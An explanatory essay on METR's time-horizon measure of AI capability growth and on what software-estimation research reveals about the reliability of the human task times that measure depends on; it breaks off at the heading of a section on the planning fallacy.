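# How reliable are human time estimates as a yardstick for AI capability growth?

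## What it means to measure AI progress in human time

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system has a given chance (50% unless otherwise stated) of completing. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. According to METR's figures, the best systems of 2019 could handle tasks that take a person a couple of seconds, and the best public systems of November 2026 can handle tasks that take a person more than three working days. METR's chart of this growth is among the most widely shared in the field. Forecasters use it to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution.

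Every point on that chart depends on the human time METR assigns to each task in the test, which is how long a qualified person would need to work to complete it. Some human times come from timing people and others from somebody's judgement. Errors in these times can distort the results in different ways. If every human time were double its true value, every system's time horizon would be doubled too, but the measured rate of progress would stay the same. If only the long tasks had inflated human times, progress would look faster than it is.

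### Why researchers wanted a new unit

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they count successes. In episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, David Rein of METR explained that AI systems do very poorly on a benchmark at first. Scores rise as developers improve their systems, until they reach 100% or a lower ceiling set by errors in the benchmark. After that, the benchmark can't distinguish a good system from a better one. Comparing the AI of 2017 with the AI of 2025 therefore required two benchmarks and an intuitive judgment of how much harder the later one was. METR wanted a single scale that would work for the whole period.

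Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They also criticized benchmarks because they often consist of artificial tasks with little economic value, and because designers often pick questions that current AI systems fail, which biases any comparison with people. They pointed out that no single benchmark allowed a meaningful comparison between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025.

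METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a short summary of the paper, notes that the AI systems of early 2025 beat experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. It suggests that the systems had most of the knowledge they needed for single steps but struggled to string many steps together. If so, a task's length should predict failure better than how hard it would be as an exam problem.

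In an interview with Rein, Daniel Filan pressed the point that measuring tasks by length leaves out the expertise they require. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes most people a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how, though far fewer people do. The two tasks would receive about the same human time, even though the equation seems harder. Rein agreed, and said METR leaves expertise out intentionally because other benchmarks already test whether AI can answer questions that few people can. Rein tentatively suggested that human time, with expertise factored out, comes closer to the number of actions a task requires. A time horizon therefore measures how much work a competent person would have to put in, but is a poor guide to how rare that competence is.

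The idea of describing AI by the length of its tasks predates METR. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, a forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, gave tasks a horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse at the task. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term "t-AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. A system counts as a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it outperforms most human experts who are given time t, such as one minute or one month. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing to express AI capabilities in terms of human time, and Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith with similar concepts.

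Ngo's t is a time limit that applies to nearly everything people do with their minds, so testing a system against it would be hard. METR made the idea measurable by narrowing it to a particular collection of tasks, setting a pass mark for each, and measuring how long people need to reach that mark.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Researchers compute a time horizon from a set of tasks called a task suite. METR's March 2025 suite (TH1) had 170 tasks, nearly all related to software. One of the shortest, which takes a person about 3 seconds, is to say which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A mid-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to infer conversion rules from examples and write a program that uses them to convert data from one format to another. One of the long tasks, which takes 8 hours, is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by a factor of thirty.

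Each task then needs a human time. Rein told AXRP that a person picked at random would give a useless one, so METR looks for people who might plausibly do such tasks in their jobs. For most tasks in TH1, METR hired people, called baseliners, to do the task under timed conditions, and took the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. Researchers estimated the rest. The geometric mean keeps one slow person from dominating the result. If three baseliners need 30 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, the ordinary average is 110 minutes, while the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is about 76 minutes.

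Next, the AI system attempts every task several times (about eight in the original paper), and METR marks each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets the pass mark at a level meant to represent human performance.

The researchers then fit a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

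p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, and t is the human time of that task. The fitting procedure chooses β and h separately for each AI system. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

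An example with invented numbers may help. Suppose an AI system attempts five tasks, 20 times each, with these results:

| Human time of the task | Successes in 20 runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 18 | 9 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 15 | 3 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 256 minutes | 5 | 1 to 3 |
| 1,024 minutes | 2 | 1 to 9 |

Each time the human time quadruples, the odds of success fall to a third of what they were. A logistic curve fits this pattern exactly, with h = 64 minutes and, in natural logarithms, β = ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. For the 16-minute task, β(ln 64 − ln 16) is 0.79 × 1.39, or 1.10, and σ(1.10) is 0.75, which matches 15 successes in 20. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at about 11 minutes, so this invented system's 80% horizon is nearly six times shorter than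 its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR's reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks with human times between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks with the same human time can evidently differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, and the curve averages over those differences.

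The quality of human times matters so much because t enters the formula as a fixed number. METR borrowed its approach from item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing in which analysts usually estimate how hard each question is from the test-takers' own answers. METR instead takes a task's difficulty from its human time. This lets it report results in minutes and hours, but it also means that the AI results cannot be used to correct a human time that is wrong.

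A system's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, though it is often misread as how long the system can work on its own. METR reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look fewer things up. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

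### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of GPT-2 at 2 seconds and that of o3, an OpenAI model of April 2025, at 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary chart tall enough for o3, the early models would all lie too close to the bottom to show how fast they had improved. METR therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 2 is as tall as the step from 10 hours to 20. Growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line on this scale, instead of the steepening curve it makes on an ordinary chart.

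METR regresses the logarithm of each model's time horizon on the model's release date. The slope of the fitted line gives the doubling time, the calendar time in which the time horizon of the best systems doubles. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues obtained 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while a doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten.

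A straight line on this chart means that the length of the tasks AI can do, measured in human time, grows at a steady rate, but AI systems may not overcome equal amounts of difficulty in equal times. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart.

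The doubling time also depends on which years the trend line covers, so a figure quoted without its period is ambiguous. Using its enlarged suite of 228 tasks (TH1.1), released in January 2026, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, with the old values used for the earliest models. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

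### The latest figures

By early 2026 the best systems were becoming too capable for TH1.1 to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. The suite had too few very long tasks to give a precise estimate, and in May METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

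METR's answer was a new suite with longer tasks (TH2). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November 2026, uses this suite and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months means doubling roughly every four months, which is reasonably close to the fitted figure given that the two horizons come from different suites. The fitted figure is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days that METR had found for recent models with TH1.1. The November figure therefore looks like a continuation of the recent pace, and like a large acceleration only when compared with the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025.

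Press accounts rounded these numbers up. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. But 27 hours is about two thirds of a 40-hour week, and "can finish" here means succeeding half the time. The exaggeration is mild, since at the current pace models would go from 27 to 40 hours in two months. Faisal's article and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both said that task length doubled roughly every four months in METR's original chart. The original paper's headline figure was seven months, and four months is closer to the later fits for recent models.

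The 27-hour figure applies to tasks where a computer or a fixed rule can check the answer. METR also tried AI systems on more open-ended work, such as designing new evaluations for METR's own use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Faisal reports that the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the longest horizons METR has published depend mainly on how long people thought the tasks would take.

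### Three meanings of "estimate"

What such a figure is worth depends on what kind of estimate it is. The word covers three different things in this subject.

Most research on software estimation is about people forecasting their own work, as when a programmer tells a manager that a new feature will take two days. The programmer knows their own skill and often knows the code. They may also have a reason to give a low estimate, and they can sometimes meet it by hurrying or leaving something out. When the job is finished, there is an actual time to compare with the estimate.

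When a METR researcher writes "20 hours" beside a task that nobody has completed under timed conditions, the figure is a judgement of how long a hypothetical qualified person would need. This is the sense of "estimated time" that matters for AI benchmarks. If nobody ever times a person doing the task, a mistake in the estimate can go uncorrected indefinitely.

Statisticians also use "estimate" for a number calculated from a sample, such as the average of several timed attempts. "Measured time" is a better name for that average because it distinguishes it from an expert's judgement. A measured time may still come from only one or two attempts, or from people who aren't typical of their profession. METR's reference page calls both the averages and the expert judgements human task duration estimates, and its calculation doesn't distinguish between them either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness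 check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR treats the human time for each task as precisely known, whether it comes from several successful attempts or from a rough guess where nobody succeeded.

AI benchmarks use both measured and estimated task times. Most of the evidence about how well people estimate software work comes from forecasts of their own work, and it applies only partly to benchmark estimates. Forecasters and benchmark raters both have to imagine work they have not seen done, and both could overlook the same routine steps. But raters have no manager to please or deadline to meet, and they have to guess at a stranger's abilities.

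## What records of software projects show about estimates and actual times

Software companies have long recorded both the hours they expected a job to take and the hours it took. In *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014), Magne Jørgensen, a researcher at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, puts the average overrun at around 30%. He also compared surveys from the 1980s with more recent ones and found little change in accuracy. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, reports that 60–80% of projects exceed their planned effort or schedule, and that most surveys give average overruns of 30–40%. The exception was the Standish Group, a consultancy whose "Chaos Report" gave 89%. Later Chaos Reports show a steep improvement, but Jørgensen thinks this is probably because the early sample contained too many troubled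 projects.

Jørgensen finds that programmers' tendency to underestimate appears mainly where suppliers compete on price. In companies that write software for their own use, it disappears, and estimates are sometimes too high. In *Time Predictions*, which draws on their review of studies from many fields, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) distinguish the size of errors from their direction. If one estimate is 10% too high and another 10% too low, the average error is 10% but the bias is zero. They found a typical average error of 20–30% and no general bias. Even in software, the median estimate was about right or slightly too high, because small tasks dominate the data. Projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20%.

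### How choosing the lowest bid produces overruns

Suppose five firms bid for a job that would take any of them 1,000 hours. Their estimates of 700, 850, 1,000, 1,150 and 1,300 hours are right on average. The client hires the firm with the lowest estimate, and the project overruns that estimate by 43%. This effect, which economists call the winner's curse, requires only that estimates vary and that clients prefer low ones.

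The same thing can happen without an auction. Jørgensen argues in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* that it could arise wherever people choose between alternatives partly on cost. *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, a working paper on investment decisions, argues that projects picked from a list will overrun even if the errors in the initial cost estimates average zero. A manager who thinks a new feature will take three months may drop the idea, while one who thinks it will take three weeks goes ahead, so only the second estimate can be compared with an actual time.

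A low bid can come from ignorance of the job or from skill, and a client can't tell which from the bids alone. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which 35 software companies bid for the same project. The 17 that had first taken part in a preliminary study bid about 70% more on average than the rest. But when the researchers hired seven companies to build the same system, the company with the lowest estimate, only 18% of the median, finished on time, within its estimated hours and with good quality.

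Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that adding about 15% to an estimate may offset the winner's curse in typical software projects with five to ten bidders. That is roughly half of the 30% average overrun. Benchmark raters aren't bidding for work, so their estimates are more comparable to in-house records.

### The spread of errors on short tasks

The average is also a poor guide to how wrong a single estimate is likely to be. Derek Jones, an analyst who has collected more than 500 software engineering datasets, reports a similar spread in most public records of short tasks. In *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), Jones writes that about 30% of estimates are accurate, 68% are within a factor of two of the actual time, and 95% are within a factor of four. *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, a later post by Jones, gives almost the same figures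 (33%, 66% and 95%) for tasks of a few hours. If a programmer estimates four hours, the job has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 2 and 8 hours, and a one-in-twenty chance of taking less than 1 hour or more than 16.

The last two of these percentages match a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of two. On such a curve, even if exactly half of all tasks finish early, the average ratio of actual to estimated time is e^(σ²/2), where σ is ln 2, which comes to 1.27. The average is above 1 because a task estimated at four hours can run over by twelve hours but can't finish more than four hours early. Errors this widely spread can therefore produce an average overrun of 27% even if the estimates aren't optimistic.

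One company's records show this lopsidedness. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) examines more than ten years of work at Software in Partnership (SiP), a small firm run by Cullum that built insurance systems. When SiP's developers estimated one hour, the median actual time was also one hour, but the geometric mean was 1.1 hours and the ordinary average was 1.36 hours. How accurate the estimates appear therefore depends on which average is used, and for time horizons the relevant one is the geometric mean.

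The SiP dataset has 10,266 task estimates made by 22 developers between 2004 and 2014. In 86% of cases, the same developer made the estimate and did the whole task. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) analysed 61,817 tasks from 45 projects. In both datasets, accuracy depended on who made the estimate, the project, and how much the estimator favoured round numbers.

Many estimates in the SiP data are round numbers, and six values account for 54% of all estimates. SiP's working day was seven hours and people were evidently thinking in days, so the estimates peak at 7, 14, 21 and 28 hours. Many estimates are for five or seven hours and very few are for six. The actual times are often rounded too. Developers seldom used the timer in SiP's software, and normally entered their hours at the end of the day. They had to account for seven hours, and from 5 p.m. the system sent them escalating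 alerts if they hadn't. Jones notes in *When task time measurements are not reported by developers* (2025) that most recorded task times are reported by the person who did the work, and that people report round numbers. Some of the "accurate" third of estimates may only look accurate because someone rounded the estimate and the actual time to the same figure.

A more recent dataset supports that suspicion. Pluutus (2026), in *Monitoring Effort Overruns in Software Maintenance*, examined 1,623 completed change requests from a five-year project at the consultancy Netcompany. Staff mostly estimated in whole hours but often logged time in quarter or half hours. Only 15.3% of the first estimates matched the final time exactly, while 53.4% were too low and 31.4% too high. If estimates within two hours of the final time count as accurate, the share rises to 38.5%.

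The SiP estimates leaned the other way. Cullum reckons that only about 30% of them were too low, because the developers sat among their clients, who came straight to their desks when work was late. After some painful early releases, the developers began adding 5–20% to their estimates, depending on the task's complexity. Both projects worked for paying clients under continuing arrangements, so the difference between 53% and 30% probably reflects local habits and incentives more than any general human tendency.

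### Why studies disagree about long tasks

A bias that grows with task length is the kind that would distort the measured rate of AI progress, and on this point the studies seem to contradict each other. Many report that people underestimate long tasks most. Jones reports the opposite pattern in nearly all the datasets of short in-house tasks: people underestimate the short tasks and overestimate the long ones. The SiP data fit the equation

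actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

In this equation, the actual time equals the estimate at about 2 hours. Tasks with shorter estimates tend to take longer than estimated, and tasks with longer estimates tend to take less time. SiP's developers took 63 hours on average for tasks they had estimated at 100 hours.

Random error alone can produce both findings from the same data. In an example with eight tasks, four would normally take 4 hours and four 16 hours. Each estimate is equally likely to be half or double the normal time. The same is true of each actual time, since work sometimes goes well and sometimes badly. If every combination occurs once for each task size, the pairs of estimated and actual hours are (2, 2), (2, 8), (8, 2) and (8, 8) for the smaller tasks, and (8, 8), (8, 32), (32, 8) and (32, 32) for the larger ones. The estimates and the actual times each add up to 100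 hours. The table gives geometric means.

| Length | Typical actual time of tasks with this estimate | Typical estimate for tasks that took this long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 32 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |

Regression to the mean can make unbiased estimates of long tasks look too high or too low, depending on how a researcher sorts the tasks. A researcher who sorts them by estimate finds that the tasks estimated at 32 hours took 16, and concludes that people overestimate long tasks. Another sorts them by actual time, finds that the tasks that took 32 hours were estimated at 16, and concludes the opposite. Both patterns appear because an unusually high estimate probably contains an upward error, and an unusually long actual time probably includes some bad luck.

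*How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?* (Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, 2012) found this split in the published research. Studies that measured project size by actual cost reported that overruns grew with size, while those that used estimated cost reported that overruns shrank or stayed the same. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen count 13 such studies, and all seven that used actual time or cost found that people underestimated larger tasks more. The 20% median overrun for projects above 100 hours needs the same caution, since the sorting effect would inflate it if the cut-off refers to actual hours.

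Jones and Cullum's equation for the SiP data explains a little over 70% of the variance in the logarithm of actual time. In a simple regression, the share of variance explained equals the slope for predicting actual time from the estimate multiplied by the slope for predicting the estimate from actual time. The first slope is the equation's exponent, 0.87, so the second must be about 0.8. This means that SiP tasks that took ten times as long had estimates only about six times as high. Sorting the tasks by actual time would therefore make long tasks look underestimated, even though the equation seems to show that they were overestimated. There may still be a real bias at SiP, where developers did pad their estimates, but the exponent of 0.87 isn't good evidence of one.

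Separating a real effect from this artefact requires setting the size of the task independently, as experimenters do. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that controlled experiments suggest people underestimate larger tasks more, but this evidence is limited to small tasks. We can't tell from project records whether the same holds for work lasting days or weeks.

The sorting effect also applies to AI benchmarks. When nobody has timed a task, researchers can only sort it by its estimated time. If the errors in those estimates are random, the tasks with the highest estimates will on average take less time than estimated, unless the raters have already adjusted their estimates towards a typical time.

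### Why minimum–maximum ranges are too narrow

When people estimate a range instead of a single number, the range is usually much too narrow. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe students who gave ranges that should have contained the actual time for a programming assignment in 98% of cases. For 43% of the students, the actual time fell outside the range. In another study, software professionals gave 90% ranges for a project, and only 10% of the individual ranges contained the actual time. After discussion in teams, the share rose to 40%. A single project is a harsh test because one piece of bad luck can push the actual time outside nearly everyone's range. As a rule of thumb for ordinary software work, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen expect a minimum–maximum range to contain the actual time in 50–70% of cases.

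People have little feel for what a confidence level means. Researchers asked four groups for ranges at 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% confidence, one level per group, and all four gave ranges of about the same width. People seem to pick a reasonable low and high figure whatever confidence level they are asked for.

Managers also tend to see a wide range as a sign of incompetence. In one study, managers compared two developers whose ranges were meant to contain the actual time in 90% of cases. One developer gave wide ranges that contained it in 80% of cases, and the other gave narrow ranges that contained it in 60%. Most managers preferred the developer with the narrow ranges and thought that person knew more about the task.

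Feedback helps a little. When professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 tasks and learned the actual time after each one, their first ten ranges contained the actual time in 64% of cases and their last ten in 81%. They were estimating other people's tasks, and developers estimating their own work stayed more overconfident. SiP's developers did not become noticeably more accurate over years of recording estimates, although the firm reviewed misses every week. Two SiP employees in sales and client management, whose estimates nobody reviewed, persistently underestimated, and Cullum thinks the lack of review was probably the cause.

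Jørgensen advises basing the range on past errors instead of intuition. By Jones's figures, a 95% range for a four-hour estimate would be 1 to 16 hours, and few programmers would be willing to give a manager a range that wide.

### Formal models against expert judgement

Researchers have tried for more than 40 years to replace judgement with formulas. Most take the form effort = a × size^b, with size often measured in lines of code. The best known is Barry Boehm's COCOMO. One difficulty is that nobody knows b. In *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016), Jones notes that published values range from 0.6 to 1.5. A program ten times as large would take about 4 times the effort at the lowest value and about 32 times at the highest.

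In *Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Boehm debated whether models or experts estimate effort better. Jørgensen had reviewed 16 studies comparing the two, and the experts were more accurate in 10 of them, often using quite unstructured methods. This surprised Jørgensen because models beat experts in most other fields. Jørgensen thinks experts did well because the relation between size and effort changes from one organisation to the next, and because experts know things a formula leaves out. For example, serious conflict between the project leader and the best programmer will slow the work, and no model Jørgensen knows of accounts for that automatically.

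Boehm did not think 10 out of 16 was conclusive, and he doubted that the studies represented ordinary practice, where estimates are poor. In one analysis, only 4 of 50 completed projects had estimates within 10% of the actual figures. Boehm also argued that critics had often tested the crudest version of COCOMO. That version came within a factor of 1.3 of actual effort for 29% of the 63 projects in its database, while a version with 15 extra inputs, such as programmer ability, did so for 78%. But these figures measure how well the model fits projects already in its database, which is much easier than predicting new ones. Jones concluded that COCOMO overfits a very small dataset.

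Boehm's better argument is that a model's estimate doesn't drop when a customer or manager applies pressure. Jørgensen replied that people supply the model's inputs, and pressure can affect those. Both agree that it is sensible to combine models with judgement. Jørgensen found in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* that expert judgement remains the usual method.

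Jones doubts that a language model could replace both, because a useful training example would need a description of the task, the code as it was before the work began, the actual time taken and the skills of the people involved. The public datasets lack one or more of these. This argument is based on the scarcity of data, not on a test of current models. Still, checking a model's estimates of human time requires reliable data on how long people actually took.

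### What the records leave out

The actual time in a company's records depends partly on the estimate. Jørgensen points out that a low estimate can lead people to cut quality, and that a high one can slow them down because work expands to fill the time available. SiP's developers often worked overtime to deliver a task by the promised release. Cullum also mentions the temptation to procrastinate until a padded estimate comes true, which would make an overestimate seem accurate at the client's expense. A close match between estimated and actual times can therefore overstate how well people predicted the work.

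The job often changes too. Netcompany staff revised the estimate at least once for 44.9% of the change requests. The requests with the most revisions ended up among the largest but often began with small estimates. Pluutus suggests that they grew as staff discovered complications during the work. The records don't fully show whether the original estimate was bad or the job later became bigger. A benchmark task has a fixed specification, which removes this source of error.

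Jørgensen's *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error* (2025) warns against treating estimation error as a direct measure of the estimator's skill. Some error is unavoidable, some comes from wrongly recorded costs, and some arises because the estimator and the analyst mean different things by an estimate. For example, a programmer who gives the most likely time will look optimistic to an analyst who compares it with the average, because long delays pull the average above the most likely time.

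Unfinished work is missing from the SiP data. When Cullum handed the data over, 1,848 tasks were still in development and SiP had cancelled another 166. The firm gave large requests a rough estimate and set them aside. If the client wanted the work, SiP usually cancelled the original entry and replaced it with smaller tasks that had their own estimates. These rough estimates were therefore among the least likely to be compared with an actual time.

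## What experiments show about how people judge task time

Project records mix the estimator's judgement with the employer's incentives and with luck during the work. Experimenters can separate these by giving two groups the same task and changing one detail of how they present it. If the groups give different estimates, that detail is the likely cause. Nobody has to do the task to find this out, but the experiment may not show which group's estimate was more accurate.

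### Numbers and words that shift an estimate

People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, software professionals estimated how long a job would take after reading the customer's expectation, which they were told to disregard. The median estimate was 160 hours in a control group that saw no figure, 300 hours among those who read "800", 100 hours among those who read "40", and 60 hours among those who read "4". The 4-hour figure lowered estimates more than the more plausible 40-hour figure did, even though it was absurd for this job.

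Jørgensen (2008), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*, reports an even larger effect. When professionals read that the customer thought 50 hours reasonable, their average estimate was 99 hours, compared with 456 hours in the control group. The instructions said the customer knew very little about the work. Most participants said afterwards that the figure hadn't influenced them at all.

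Psychologists have several explanations. A low number may bring quick solutions to mind, people may start from the number and stop adjusting too soon, or they may take it as a hint from whoever is asking. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suspect that more than one of these contributes.

The anchor can be the estimator's own previous answer. In Grimstad and Jørgensen's *A Preliminary Study of Sequence Effects in Judgment-based Software Development Work-Effort Estimation*, 56 professionals from one company were randomly split into two groups. The median estimate for the same medium-sized task was 195 hours among those who had just estimated a large task and 95 hours among those who had just estimated a small one.

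Even the unit of time affects estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that when 74 professionals estimated a small task, those answering in workdays gave the equivalent of 88 hours, and those answering in hours gave 45. For a larger task, the figures were 335 and 224 hours. People may reasonably take a request for an answer in days as a sign that the task is big.

Asking how much work people can do in a given time, instead of how long the work will take, has a similar effect. IT professionals thought they could finish about 20% of a project in 20 hours, but only 50% in 100 hours. The first answer implies twice the speed of the second. A benchmark author who asks "could an expert do this in a day?" may therefore get a more optimistic answer than one who asks how long an expert would need.

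The wording of a task description can change how long people think the task will take. Jørgensen's *Human judgment in planning and estimation of software projects* describes a test in which 65 professionals received the same programming task with slightly different wording. The median estimate was 40 hours when the description called the job a "minor extension", 50 hours when it called it an "extension", and 80 hours when it asked for "new functionality".

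Irrelevant text tends to push estimates up. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a specification for a small program that takes photographs with a webcam. Developers who read only the specification gave a median estimate of 66 hours. Those who also read a long, irrelevant paragraph about the dating company that wanted the program gave a median of 90 hours. In an experiment with students, Jørgensen used wide margins and large type to stretch one page to seven without changing the words. The average estimate rose from 117 to 173 hours.

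### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Most of these effects could make an estimate too high or too low at any task length. An error that grows with task length would affect the measured rate of AI progress more. Only experiments that control the size of the task can isolate such an error.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe one such experiment, in which people watched a circle on a screen and then held down a key for what they thought was the same length of time. In the first week the circle appeared for between 494 and 847 milliseconds, and people made the longest intervals too short and the shortest too long. A week later the range was 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and people made the 847-millisecond interval, which was now the shortest, too long. Their judgements drifted towards the middle of the range they had recently seen.

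A rater estimating times for benchmark tasks that range from minutes to weeks might also lean towards a typical value, giving the longest tasks too little time and the shortest too much. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that this is sensible when one is very unsure, because it reduces the average error. But the experiments used only brief intervals and small jobs such as counting sheets of paper, so they establish at most a plausible direction for the error.

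### Do the effects survive in paid work?

Participants in laboratory experiments spend little time on each estimate, work alone and have nothing at stake. To find out how much this matters, Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 software companies, mostly in Eastern Europe and South Asia, to estimate the same five projects. The companies didn't know they were in an experiment. They received about $1,500 on average, expected to spend 40 to 200 hours on the estimates, and knew they would not get the contracts, so they had no reason to bid low. For each project, some companies received an altered specification.

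Anchoring had a much smaller effect on companies than in the laboratory. One altered specification mentioned a preliminary budget worth about 100 hours of work, with a note that the figure was not based on any knowledge of the real cost. Companies that saw it gave a median estimate of 724 hours, 24% lower than the 956 hours estimated by the rest. In the laboratory, an anchor of similar relative size (about a tenth of the control group's estimate) had lowered estimates by 78%. Spreading the same text over 12 pages instead of 3 raised the median only from 295 to 330 hours.

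The largest effect came from a tight schedule. When the client said it expected the system within three weeks, the median estimate fell from 214 to 142 hours. If anything, a rushed schedule should add hours, because it requires more people and so more coordination.

In a 2008 presentation, Jørgensen called the budget and schedule effects large. The later journal article put more emphasis on the effects being smaller than in the laboratory. In *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, a review of that article, Aranda (2011) adds that most of the effects seemed to be present but were often not statistically significant.

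The estimates differed far more between companies than the alterations changed them. For one project they ranged from 17 to 1,160 hours. Even without the top and bottom quarters, the highest estimate for each project was two to three times the lowest. Some of this variation reflects real differences in how the companies would have built the system. Averaging many estimates reduces the effect of such disagreement, but not the effect of an anchor that every rater has seen.

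Benchmark raters probably fall between the two settings. They know the field and want to be accurate, but few can spend a working day on each task. Jørgensen suspects that the laboratory effects are strong partly because participants have little time to make their estimates, and people in a hurry rely more on surface clues.

### The same professional, the same task, twice

Estimates also vary when the task and its presentation stay the same. In Grimstad and Jørgensen's *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, seven experienced consultants estimated 60 tasks on a database system they had worked with before, in three half-day sessions about a month apart. The researchers had included six tasks twice, in different sessions, without telling the consultants.

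Grimstad and Jørgensen's experiment gave 42 pairs of estimates, each pair made by the same person for the same task. They measured how far the higher estimate exceeded the lower, so 10 hours in one session and 15 in another is a 50% difference. The mean difference was 71% and the median was 50%. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later 30 hours for the same task. Another went from 7 hours to 20. All seven consultants at least doubled or halved one of their estimates.

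The mean difference was 93% for tasks with both estimates above eight hours and 68% for the rest, so small tasks don't explain the result. Adding up each person's six estimates before comparing them only reduced the median difference to 36%. The consultants' consistency had no clear link to their accuracy in an earlier experiment, but seven people are too few to settle whether one exists.

Inconsistency limits accuracy. If a person estimates the same task at 10 hours once and 15 hours another time, and the right answer is midway between, both estimates are off by 20% even though the person has no bias. On a logarithmic scale, the 42 pairs imply that the random part of a single estimate has a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.5. Jones's records of short tasks suggest a standard deviation of a factor of two for estimation errors as a whole. If both figures held for the same people,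 inconsistency alone would account for more than a third of the variance in their errors.

The project records showed that people don't allow for errors of this size when they give a range. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that overconfidence falls greatly when people are asked how likely the actual time is to fall between half and double the estimate, instead of being asked for a range that is 90% certain. Asking for a probability doesn't help when the range is narrow, however. Developers thought they had at least a 60% chance of coming within 10% of their estimates, but only 15% of projects did.

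### The planning fallacy

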